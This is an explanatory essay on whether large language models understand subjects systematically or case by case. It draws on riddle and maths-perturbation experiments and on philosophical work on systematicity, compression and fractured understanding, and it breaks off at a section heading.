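# Do Large Language Models Understand Systematically or Only Case by Case? The Evidence and What It Means for Trust

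## What it means to understand something, and what a language model does

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Their answers are often correct in law, medicine, mathematics and many other subjects, and researchers disagree about why. A model may understand how the parts of a subject depend on one another, which would let it answer many different questions correctly. Or it may have learned a large number of unconnected skills, each suited to the kind of case it was learned from. On familiar questions, both kinds of model would give much the same answers.

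A language model can solve a riddle and still fail on a version altered so that the literal answer is correct. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The stock explanation is that Sunday is his horse. If the last "Sunday" is changed to "Monday", no trick is needed, since a man who arrives on Sunday and stays one night leaves on Monday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on thirty such pairs, ten times each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 97.7% of the genuine riddles right and 34.6% of the altered ones. The average for all nine models fell from 84.9% to 50.7%. A hundred adults, who answered six items each, did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the genuine ones. In nine out of ten of their errors on the altered riddles, the models gave a clever reinterpretation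 where a literal answer would do.

The researchers also gave each model the opening words of every genuine riddle and asked for the rest word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, but also to get the altered version wrong. We would expect this if models recall the answer along with the wording. The evidence is limited, because all nine models ran with extended reasoning off, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only ten points, from 96.0% to 86.0%. A trick answer is also a reasonable guess when a question ends "How is this possible?", since that wording suggests a trick and nearly every riddle online has one. However, the people in the experiment saw the same wording and mostly didn't give trick answers.

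### Understanding and knowing

Whether a model that fails in this way lacks understanding depends partly on what the word means. Philosophers tend to start from ordinary usage, in which understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected. A person can know a single fact without seeing such connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of someone who learns that it is raining by opening their eyes, but has no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding even a small event requires connections. To understand why a cup of coffee spilled, a person has to link the spill to something else, such as the knee that jostled the table. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a student who memorises many facts from a textbook and so knows a lot but understands very little. It is much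 harder to imagine someone who understands a lot but knows very little.

The philosopher James Woodward ties understanding to questions about what would have happened if things had been different, which suggests a way to tell it apart from memorisation. For example, a person needs to see why the coffee spilled to work out what a lid would have changed, and merely memorising the fact that it spilled isn't enough.

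The most useful framework for machines comes from a group of philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, so a claim about understanding should name both. The system might be LLMs as a class, one trained model, that model with internet access, or the model together with the person guiding it. The target might be English syntax, the meanings of words, or a patient's anxiety. The question "Does AI understand language?" specifies neither. For the riddle figures, the system is nine particular models without extended reasoning, and the target is riddles.

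Chen and colleagues then sort the views on what the relation is. On a *model-based* account, understanding consists of having internal representations or procedures that match the structure of the target. ("Model" here means an inner picture of the subject, as a map is a model of a city, not a language model.) On an *ability-based* account, understanding consists of being able to do things such as predict, solve problems, or answer questions about what would happen if something changed. People can combine the two accounts.

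Either account can add a requirement about causal history. Suppose an image classifier labels a picture "class 949". The label refers to strawberries because the classifier learned that class from pictures of strawberries, which human coders had marked as such. Some philosophers argue that an LLM's word "strawberry" refers to strawberries in a similar way, through the people who wrote its training text and had encountered the fruit. Critics reply that reference requires bodily contact with the world, or an intention to communicate, and that LLMs have neither. The other optional requirement is experience, meaning that a system must feel something to understand certain things.

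### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

To show how much hangs on the choice of account, Chen and colleagues compare two very simple systems. Each takes a number of seconds and returns the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP is a table of past observations, with one entry for one second, another for two seconds, and so on. EQUATION computes

d = ½ × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds it returns 19.6 metres. On the same test, LOOK-UP is right on 83% of the inputs and EQUATION on 76%. The formula can do worse because it leaves out air resistance, whereas the observations in the table already include its effects.

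Two imaginary scientists accept all of this and still disagree about whether LOOK-UP or EQUATION has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because it scores higher. Dr Decode chooses EQUATION because it captures something about how the distances come about. More data of the same kind would not settle the matter, because Dr Benchmark thinks a good score is at least part of what understanding is, while Dr Decode thinks it is only indirect and possibly misleading evidence of something else.

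A model-based account supports Dr Decode, since EQUATION contains the dependence of distance on time and LOOK-UP contains only a list. Whether an ability-based account supports Dr Benchmark depends on which abilities count. LOOK-UP has no entry for 2.5 seconds, so it fails there, while EQUATION returns 30.6 metres. With 1.6 in place of 9.8, the same formula covers falls on the Moon, where the table would need a new set of measurements. So somebody who cares only about performance can still prefer EQUATION, provided the test includes new cases. A requirement about history makes the comparison less clear. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct connection to objects falling through air on Earth, which might support a claim that it understands those falls, though hardly that it understands gravity.

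Both core accounts have problems. A system could contain the right structure without using it. Most people would hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if that person kept misapplying it, even if a brain scan found the law somewhere in their brain. Defining understanding by abilities raises a different problem, because tests can cover only some cases. If EQUATION predicts falls in a vacuum well, that doesn't settle whether it understands falling objects or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum. One reason to look inside a system is to help answer such questions.

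The case for Dr Benchmark is also stronger than the Moon example suggests. EQUATION's law is strictly false of any fall through air, and philosophers disagree about how much falsehood is compatible with understanding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catherine Elgin points out that Copernicus advanced the understanding of planetary motion even though his central claim, that the Earth goes round the sun in a circle, was false. Duncan Pritchard responds to such cases by arguing that scientists can use an idealisation without believing it. A physicist who uses ½gt² knows not to trust it for a feather, whereas EQUATION would return the same figure for a feather as for a stone. Knowing where a rule stops working is part of understanding it, and EQUATION is no better than the table in that respect.

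### How a language model works

A neural network is a very large mathematical function full of adjustable numbers, its weights. Simple units sit in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds up the results, applies a further small function and passes the outcome to the next layer. Text enters a language model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe what happens next. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and at every layer it revises that list in the light of other tokens nearby and far off. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this is how the numbers for "it" can come to reflect "class". From the final layer comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens so far:

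P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

For example, "be" should get a high probability after "To be or not to". To write a reply, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs the longer text through the network again.

Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes websites, books, articles and code, often trillions of words in total, and assigns probabilities to the next token at each point. The error is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, so a p of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1 and a p of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the process repeats. After pretraining, the network continues text well but follows instructions poorly, so developers train it further in posttraining. They first use examples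 of prompts with suitable responses, and then responses that people have ranked, to make helpful, honest and harmless ones more likely.

Many recent models also write out their working before they answer, in what researchers call *reasoning tokens*. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) explains that these tokens help because they give the network a memory it can write to and change as it goes, which it otherwise lacks. *State over Tokens* (2025) reports that they make the final answer more accurate, but warns that when training rewards only that answer, nothing requires the working to be an accurate account of how the model reached it.

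Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer that an LLM cannot understand anything because it was trained to predict tokens, since the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Suppose the training text gives the distance a stone falls in one, two and three seconds. The prediction error goes down whether the weights come to store each distance or to compute ½gt². Next-token training can therefore produce a LOOK-UP or an EQUATION, and we can find out which it produced, and for which subjects, only by studying the finished model.

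The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of LOOK-UP, a machine that holds intelligent conversations by searching a database of every possible exchange. LLMs differ from this machine because they can memorise only a limited amount and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Millière and Buckner write that the more careful sceptic accepts this, but says that models do well on cases close enough to their training examples and become unreliable further out.

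### What a benchmark score measures

Researchers usually test for understanding with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. A model's score is the share it gets right. Because the score is an average, it can hide large differences between kinds of question. In the experiment by Fascendini and colleagues, the nine models scored 67.9% across both kinds of riddle, and the people scored 65.8%. A benchmark that mixed the two kinds would have shown a near tie, even though the models and the people had opposite strengths and weaknesses.

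The same worry applies even when a model scores well. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a doctor with a puzzling patient and a model that scores 95% on a test of medical diagnosis. The model could have reached that score by relying on shortcuts and superficial cues, and the doctor needs to know whether it is right about this patient, whose case is unusual. She could check the model's record on similar cases, but to know which cases are similar, she would need to know what disease the patient has, which is what she is trying to find out.

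Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the subject. The training text may have included the test questions or near copies. When people take a test, examiners can rely on background assumptions about how people pass. A law student who does well on the bar exam has probably also learned to handle cases that the exam leaves out. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 reached the top 10% on that exam. Inferring legal understanding from a machine's score needs a separate argument. Low scores also need careful interpretation, since an awkward format can hide real competence.

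### Consciousness is a separate question

LOOK-UP and EQUATION differ in how their answers relate to one another, and nobody supposes that either feels anything. We can likewise ask whether an LLM's competence is systematic without deciding whether the model is conscious. Even in people, the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether they understand. The philosopher Henk de Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a conspiracy theorist, who has a strong feeling of understanding without actually understanding.

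A few accounts do tie understanding to conscious experience. Some philosophers think that understanding requires imagination, which they treat as a conscious experience. Someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth may understand this more deeply, or in a different way, after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Others say that understanding someone's grief requires some experience of what grief is like. If they are right, a system without experience lacks that sort of understanding, however orderly its answers are. Chen and colleagues think it plausible that experience matters mainly as a cause of understanding. Perhaps a person can form the right inner picture of love only by having loved, but the understanding consists in having that picture.

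### Systematic, pointwise and fragile

*Systematic understanding* is a grasp of how the elements of a subject depend on one another, from which correct answers to many different cases follow. *Pointwise understanding* is competence on particular cases with nothing connecting them, so success on one is little evidence of success on the next. The second term is a working label, close to what Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called "punctate" minds. *Insofar As I Think LLMs “Don’t Really Understand Things”*, a 2025 forum post, illustrates the contrast with a bag of photographs, each showing a small piece of a world map that has since been forgotten. A person would assemble the pictures into one map again. On the sceptical view that the post tries out, an LLM just has the bag and can string together three or four pictures when a question requires it.

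Several commenters objected that people also rely on bags of rules of thumb. One had played a strategy game for dozens of hours using two such rules, about food and industry, before noticing that they contradicted each other. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to treat systematic and pointwise understanding as the ends of a scale. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) does this, placing pure memorisation at one end, a compact and general inner model at the other, and most real systems in between. A model's place on the scale can also vary by subject.

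*Fragile understanding* is competence that disappears when the wording, context or task changes in ways that should not matter. A model that could name the day after Sunday when asked plainly, but got it wrong when the question was part of a riddle, would have a fragile understanding of the days of the week. Fragility often goes with pointwise understanding, but either can occur without the other. A table with an entry for every hundredth of a second would be as pointwise as LOOK-UP but would seldom fail on ordinary questions about falls. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how an LLM can contain a sound general procedure and still go wrong because cruder mechanisms overwhelm it. Its answers would then look like those of a system that had never grasped the subject.

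## Philosophical accounts of systematic understanding

The contrast between systematic and pointwise understanding grew out of a dispute about human minds. In the 1980s, a movement called connectionism proposed that the mind is a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. LLMs are networks of this kind. On the older, "classical" view, thinking consists of operations on symbols, and a thought has parts as a sentence has words. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), defended the classical view by pointing to a pattern in what people can understand.

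### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument starts with language. People who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", a property Fodor and Pylyshyn call *systematicity*. Someone who learned English from a phrase book that pairs whole sentences with their meanings could lack it, because they could learn any page without the others. They might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Nobody knows their native language in this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn locate systematicity in grammar rather than vocabulary, because a person can learn the word "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer".

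The two sentences about John go together because both consist of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, and the words mean the same in each. Anyone who has mastered the pattern and the words can therefore understand both. If sentences had no parts, these two would have no more in common than the words "rabbit" and "tree", and understanding one would be no help with the other. Idioms fit this explanation too. Knowing "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help much with "the man kicked the bucket", because the words don't have their usual meanings there.

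Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thought is also systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John, so thoughts must have parts too. They expect the same of most animals. It would be strange if a creature could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle, but could never learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. They admit that this is an empirical bet and that there are exceptions, such as the shape of a predator, which an animal may recognise as a whole. They also argue that reasoning is systematic. Someone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from a version with four names, can also infer it from a version with three.

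A mind without systematicity would be *punctate*. It might, for example, be able to think exactly seventy-four unrelated thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that no minds are punctate and that this is not an accident. A symbol system that can build "John loves the girl" already has everything it needs to build "the girl loves John". In a network, by contrast, a separate unit might stand for each whole thought, and the network could have either unit without the other. A designer could include both, but in Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, that would only stipulate that minds are systematic, when the theory needs a mechanism that makes them so.

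### Why a complete list explains nothing

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) uses a small example to show what a network with all the right units would still be missing. In the example, a population of minds has a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where a can be read as Ann, b as Bill and R as "sees". The simplest way to store this language is probably a list with four entries. A mind with that list handles every sentence correctly, so its behaviour is perfectly systematic.

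Now suppose that every mind in the population has all four sentences. The list doesn't explain why none has only three, since deleting bRa leaves a valid list of three. But if the minds have two names and a relation that accepts any name on either side, we can't remove bRa alone without adding a special rule against it. Removing the name b would remove all three sentences that contain it.

The difference matters when someone has tested only part of the language. Suppose a system gets aRa, aRb and bRb right. These successes are good evidence that it will also get bRa right if it builds sentences from parts, but hardly any evidence if it has a list.

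Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could behave systematically, but they suggested that connectionists should see networks as the hardware on which a symbol system runs. Millière and Buckner describe this as a dilemma in which neural networks either fail to capture systematicity or capture it only by implementing a symbol system. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, distinguish systematic behaviour from systematic representations and point out that many tests presented as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn measure only behaviour.

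### Smolensky's reply and Aizawa's objection

Connectionists objected early on that the argument misdescribed them. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, noted that connectionists had often tried to build structured representations in networks, so the dispute could not mainly be about whether to have such representations. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out one way to build them. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, he accepted that systematicity follows automatically from using symbols but takes considerable ingenuity to achieve in a network.

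Smolensky's method represents each thing (a *filler*) and each part it can play (a *role*) as a list of numbers, or vector. It then binds a filler to a role with a tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a grid. For a minimal example, let John be (1, 0) and the girl (0, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 0) and the role of loved one (0, 1). With ⊗ for the tensor product and a semicolon between the rows of each grid, the two thoughts are

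John ⊗ lover + girl ⊗ loved = [1 0; 0 1]

girl ⊗ lover + John ⊗ loved = [0 1; 1 0]

The two thoughts have different grids, whereas simply adding the vectors for John and the girl would give (1, 1) for both and not show who loves whom. The network can also recover the parts from the grids. Multiplying the first grid by the lover vector gives (1, 0), which is John, and multiplying the second by the same vector gives (0, 1), which is the girl.

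Smolensky's scheme uses the same vector for John whether he is the lover or the loved. This avoids a problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn had found in an earlier proposal, which used one basic feature for John-as-lover and another for John-as-loved. Those features are no more closely related to each other than either is to "has a handle". The remaining objection is that networks in general don't have to work this way. Goodale and Mascarenhas say that network-based accounts have so far explained systematicity only by placing strong constraints on the networks' design.

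The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that symbol systems face the same objection. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes his example of a machine with the symbols John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the three reversed sentences. The sentences have parts that keep their meanings across sentences, yet the machine can represent that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. So having parts isn't enough for systematicity. A system must also be able to combine them freely, and being a symbol system doesn't guarantee that it can.

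Aizawa compares explaining systematicity to a problem in astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could account for this only by adding an assumption that tied the two planets' motions to the Sun's. In Copernicus's system, the same fact follows from the arrangement of the orbits. The philosopher Robert Hadley thought that both symbol systems and networks explain systematicity, since it follows from either theory once we add suitable assumptions. Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, replies that this sets the standard too low, because the added assumptions are arbitrary in both cases, like the one that gave Ptolemy the right result.

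Goodale and Mascarenhas answer examples like Aizawa's machine by arguing that symbol systems are systematic only *by default*. To create a gap, someone has to complicate the grammar, for instance by dividing the names into those that may come first and those that may not. This seems right, and it makes the example much less convincing, since Aizawa's machine needs extra instructions in order to do less. But it also weakens the original conclusion. The argument now favours symbol systems because they explain the pattern more simply, not because they make it inevitable. *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments* treats it as an inference to the simplest and least ad hoc explanation. Aizawa's own verdict is milder than his example suggests. The closing chapter of his book, *Putting Matters in Perspective*, calls the result a "partial vindication" of the classical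 view, which explains some of the systematic relations in thought that its rivals don't.

None of this settles whether any particular LLM is systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked what follows from a system being a neural network, and very little follows in either direction. Training might produce something like Smolensky's bindings or something closer to a list of individual cases.

### The Generality Constraint

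Fodor and Pylyshyn treated systematicity as a fact about minds that a theory should explain. The philosopher Gareth Evans had already proposed something stronger in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), where a similar property is a condition for having thoughts in the first place. His Generality Constraint requires that a thinker who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G" and "b is F". (*On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* notes that other areas of the philosophy of mind also discuss systematicity, sometimes under the name "generality".)

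Evans held that thinking the soup is hot draws on two abilities. One is the ability to think about the soup, which is also used in thinking that it is salty or finished. The other is the ability to think of something as hot. On his view, someone who can think that the lake is cold but can't even consider whether it is hot lacks the second ability, and their apparent thought about hot soup is a fixed response to one situation. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, so nobody has to be able to think that the number seven is hot.

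The constraint concerns what a thinker can consider, so an LLM can lack a fact without violating it, just as a person who doesn't know the lake's temperature can still wonder about it. Printing "the lake is hot" isn't enough to satisfy the constraint, since a program that shuffles words at random could do that. The LLM would have to be able to use the new combination, for example by inferring that the lake has no ice on it and that swimmers may get burned. It would have to do this for all the subjects and properties it can deal with, and it would have to use the same ability to think of things as hot for both soup and lakes.

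Both requirements are hard to check. Nearly all ordinary word combinations occur somewhere in an LLM's training text, so success with them may come from memory. Vegner and colleagues recommend a scale devised by Hadley, which grades a system by how far sentences can depart from its training before it fails to handle them. A system with *weak* systematicity can handle familiar words in new combinations if each word appeared in the same grammatical position in training. After training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can handle "Mary loves John". *Quasi-systematicity* extends this to sentences that contain other clauses. A system with *strong* systematicity can also handle words in positions they never occupied in training, such as a name used as a subject after appearing only as an object. Strong systematicity is the closest to what people do. To test for it,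 researchers have to control the training text, as Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni did with small artificial languages.

Whether a model uses one ability in both cases depends on its internal workings. Millière and Buckner describe some encouraging evidence from certain tasks, in which LLMs keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity by adding vectors called "binding IDs" to their representations of both. This sort of mechanism could attach "hot" to a lake as easily as to soup. But researchers have found it only on those tasks, and the constraint applies to everything a thinker can think about.

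### What behaviour cannot settle

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block uses an imagined conversation machine to argue that how a system produces its answers would matter even if every answer were correct. He limits the length of a conversation to, say, an hour. Only finitely many typed conversations fit into an hour, so in principle programmers could write down every one in which the machine's replies are sensible. When the tester types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. At each later turn, it finds one that matches everything typed so far.

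Block's machine could pass for an intelligent person, but the only intelligence involved is that of its programmers. If a person and the machine can give equally good answers while only the person is intelligent, then intelligence depends partly on how the answers come about, and the same reasoning applies to understanding. The machine could reply sensibly about John loving the girl and about the girl loving John, but the two replies would come from separate entries, so a programmer could delete one without affecting the other.

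Nobody could build Block's machine in practice. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if only one string in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, 10²⁰⁰ would be left. Block accepted this because his claim was about what intelligence is, but it limits how far his argument applies to real systems. A machine with limited memory that answers a large and varied range of new questions can't be looking up its answers in a complete list, so behaviour can rule out the most extreme alternative to understanding.

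Good performance on a task can't easily rule out explanations less extreme than a memorized list of answers. Vegner and colleagues give an example from animal research. In one task, an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mixed one. Researchers took success as evidence that the animal had a concept of sameness, but later experiments showed that some animals were only responding to how varied a set of items was. These animals had no list of answers, yet they lacked the concept the task was supposed to test for. Millière and Buckner distinguish more generally between *performance*, how well a system does on a task, and *competence*, the underlying ability. Good performance is evidence of competence, but further evidence can overturn it.

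### Freeborn's four conditions

An account of understanding that applies to machines therefore has to say what should be going on inside them. Freeborn proposes one that requires neither language nor consciousness. On his account, a system systematically understands a property of some target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- The system contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target, where "adequate" means good enough for the purpose at hand.
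- The model tracks the property systematically, without memorising it.
- There are *bridge principles*, which are stable links between the elements of the model and the elements of the target.
- The system can use the model to derive facts about the property, at least approximately.

In one case, Freeborn applies the conditions to a small transformer, the type of network used in most LLMs. He trained it to do addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. The training data covered 60% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. The target is this kind of arithmetic, and the property is which answer is correct for each pair. The model is the function that the network learned. The bridge principles include the token that stands for each number and the rule that the highest-scoring output is the answer. The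 network derives an answer when it runs. Under the fourth condition, information that a researcher extracts from a network's activity doesn't count towards the system's understanding if the network itself never uses it.

The second condition did not hold at first. The network soon got nearly all the training pairs right but did badly on pairs it had not seen. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly perfect, which researchers call *grokking*. Freeborn analysed the trained network's scores for all possible inputs and found the kind of regular pattern we would expect if the scores depended mainly on the sum of the two numbers. Scores memorised pair by pair would tend to be much less regular.

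### Compression

To say more exactly what memorising is, Freeborn uses a test based on how briefly a set of data can be described. A hypothesis H achieves genuine compression of the data D if

L(H) + L(D given H) < L(D)

Here L is the length of the shortest description, in bits. L(D) is the number of bits needed to list the data directly, L(H) is the number needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D given H) is the number needed to fill in whatever the hypothesis leaves out.

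Suppose we have 1,000 measurements of falling objects, and each takes 20 bits to write down. The full list takes 20,000 bits. Now suppose a 200-bit formula predicts each measurement so closely that correcting the prediction takes only 2 bits. The formula and corrections together take 200 + 1,000 × 2 = 2,200 bits, about a ninth of the length of the list. If the measurements were random numbers, each would still need 20 bits, so including the formula would raise the total to 20,200.

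The saving also depends on the amount of data. With eleven measurements, the list takes 220 bits and the formula 222, so the formula is shorter only with twelve or more. This is why a list suits the language with four sentences. With a hundred names instead of two, the same language would have 10,000 sentences, and storing the names and one rule for combining them would take far less space. LOOK-UP and EQUATION differ in the same way, since the table needs a new entry for every new time and the formula doesn't. For Freeborn, pure memorisation is the limiting case of no compression, where the description grows with the number of examples. Block's machine is about as close to that limit as possible.

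Compression isn't sufficient for understanding, however, because shortcuts compress data too. In a set of 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, nearly all the cows might be standing on grass and nearly all the camels on sand. Given the pictures, listing the correct labels takes one bit each, or 1,000 bits. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" might take 50 bits to state. If it fails for 20 photographs, identifying each exception takes 10 bits, which adds 200. The rule and its exceptions therefore compress the labels to 250 bits, but a system that used this rule would call a cow on a beach a camel, because the rule depends on the background rather than the animal.

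Freeborn therefore also requires that the compression capture something stable about the target. His test for this is to change things that shouldn't matter and see whether the prediction stays the same:

p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω))

In this formula, p̂ is the prediction that system S makes about a situation ω, and π is a change that leaves the property in question as it was, such as moving the cow to a beach. The more kinds of such change that leave a system's predictions the same, the more it understands. Freeborn accepts that the choice of which changes shouldn't matter depends on our interests. The background is irrelevant to someone identifying animals but central for someone studying where they live.

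### The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis

Freeborn's *Fractured Understanding Hypothesis* is that deep learning systems (neural networks with many layers) often acquire systematic understanding, but typically in pieces. He compares their understanding with a scientific ideal in which a few principles, stated in symbols, account for many different facts, as Newton's laws do for the motion of both cannonballs and planets.

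Freeborn uses the planet Mars to show how a system can fall short of this ideal. He trained one system on some of Tycho Brahe's observations to predict Mars's position in the sky from the date. It reproduced the recorded positions, filled in the dates between them, and captured real regularities such as the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards. But it contained nothing that corresponds to an orbit. In another version, Freeborn made the system fit an ellipse around the Sun and calculate the positions from that. It estimated a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (a measure of how far the orbit is from a circle) of 0.096. The modern figures are about 687 days and 0.093. Freeborn admits that it is debatable how far this counts as understanding by a deep learning system, since he had built much of Kepler's discovery into it.

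The hypothesis describes five kinds of fragmentation. A network's internal variables may not match the natural variables of its subject, as when the system that directly predicted positions learned curves over time rather than an orbit. It may have many local rules instead of a few general ones. Because it treats regions of its input differently, a small, irrelevant change can move a question across a boundary between regions and produce a very different answer. It may depend on cues that are reliable only in its training data, like the grass in the photographs. Even a network that tracks the right property may mix the underlying factors together, so it can't separate them and recombine them elsewhere.

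Freeborn describes the result using the philosopher Ioannis Votsis's distinction between unified and "monstrous" theories. In a unified theory, evidence for one part also supports the others. A monstrous theory is a collection of separate claims, each supported only by its own evidence, and pointwise understanding is monstrous in this sense. The network that learned addition was close to monstrous before it grokked, when a correct answer to 110 + 5 gave little reason to expect a correct answer to 40 + 90. Once a single procedure produced both answers, getting the first right was good evidence that the network would get the second right.

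Large networks are prone to fractured understanding because they are flexible enough to fit their data with a patchwork of separate solutions, and training, which improves the network in small steps, often finds a patchwork before anything more unified. Once the patchwork works well, little pushes the network towards a more unified solution. The addition network had an extra push because its training penalised large weights and so favoured simpler solutions. Without that penalty, according to Freeborn, it would have gone on memorising indefinitely.

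This explanation is plausible, but the worked cases support only part of the hypothesis, that small networks can acquire real understanding of well-defined subjects. The claim that such understanding is usually fractured rests more on other researchers' findings about shortcuts and on the general argument about training. Human understanding can be fractured too. Freeborn points out that a physicist catching a ball relies on a tacit feel for how balls move that would probably fail on the Moon, yet he counts that feel as real understanding. Queloz and Beckmann also describe many mechanisms working side by side, but they object to the word "fractured".

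Freeborn mentions that LLMs seem to do arithmetic with a collection of partial rules, but he leaves a proper treatment of LLMs for later work. He thinks that work should ask first whether LLMs systematically understand language, and then whether that also gives them an understanding of the world that language describes. An LLM might learn everything about how people use the words "lake" and "hot" without having any internal model of how lakes heat up. The two questions need different evidence, and Freeborn thinks that treating them as one has caused much of the confusion in the debate.

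## Experiments that reword the question

Freeborn's test of changing something that shouldn't matter is easy to run on a language model. Researchers take a question with an agreed answer, edit its wording, spelling, layout or order, and see whether the model still gets it right. An edit that leaves the correct answer unchanged is a *meaning-preserving perturbation*, and a model's *brittleness* is how much such edits change whether it answers correctly. Anyone who knows that Mercury is the planet nearest the Sun can say so whether the question uses "nearest" or "closest". If a model succeeds on one wording and fails on the other, its understanding is fragile.

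Related experiments change the names and numbers in a maths problem. New numbers usually change the correct answer, but the method stays the same, so a model that has learned the method should do about equally well on both versions.

### School mathematics with new names and numbers

In 2024, a team led by Melanie Sclar found that trivial differences in format, such as capital letters, spacing or separators, could change a model's score considerably. The same year, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced a test called GSM-Symbolic. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school maths problems, into templates and generated 50 variants from each. For example, a template might turn "Maria buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs and breaks 3" into "Ken buys 7 boxes of 8 eggs and breaks 5", which changes the answer from 21 to 51. Some versions also added an irrelevant clause, such as the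 colour of the boxes. The 25 models they tested, from 2023 and 2024, scored consistently lower on the variants than on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs' logical reasoning is limited.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) argue that the statistics don't support such a general conclusion. For a model that solves about 80% of the problems, the score on the 100 originals has a standard error of up to four percentage points, so a fall of three points could easily be chance. The 50 variants of a problem also aren't independent tests, because a hard template makes all of them hard. Długosz and colleagues re-ran the comparison of originals and variants on 20 of the 25 models with a method that allows for this, and found a statistically significant change in only eight.

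They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem, which gives about 1.9 for Maria's eggs and 2.4 for Ken's. Adjusting for the larger numbers explained half of the remaining cases. A model that makes mistakes on larger multiplications is weak at arithmetic, which is different from depending on a familiar problem's exact wording. In five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short computer program instead of a worked answer.

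This weakens the argument from consistency. Every model faced the same 100 originals, so if those were slightly easier than their variants, every model would do worse on the variants. The other twelve models may still have been affected, since a test based on 100 originals can miss a modest decline.

Some later models still lose points. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that three models scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on the original GSM8K, though all three are very small by current standards, with at most eight billion weights. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, scored 70.5% on GSM-Symbolic after ordinary training on worked solutions and 78.4% after training that concentrated on the logical relations in each problem. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.4 can also lose points on GSM8K when the text contains errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), it solved 97 of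 100 problems in clean text, 93 with keyboard typos and 82 with swapped letters.

### Brittlebench

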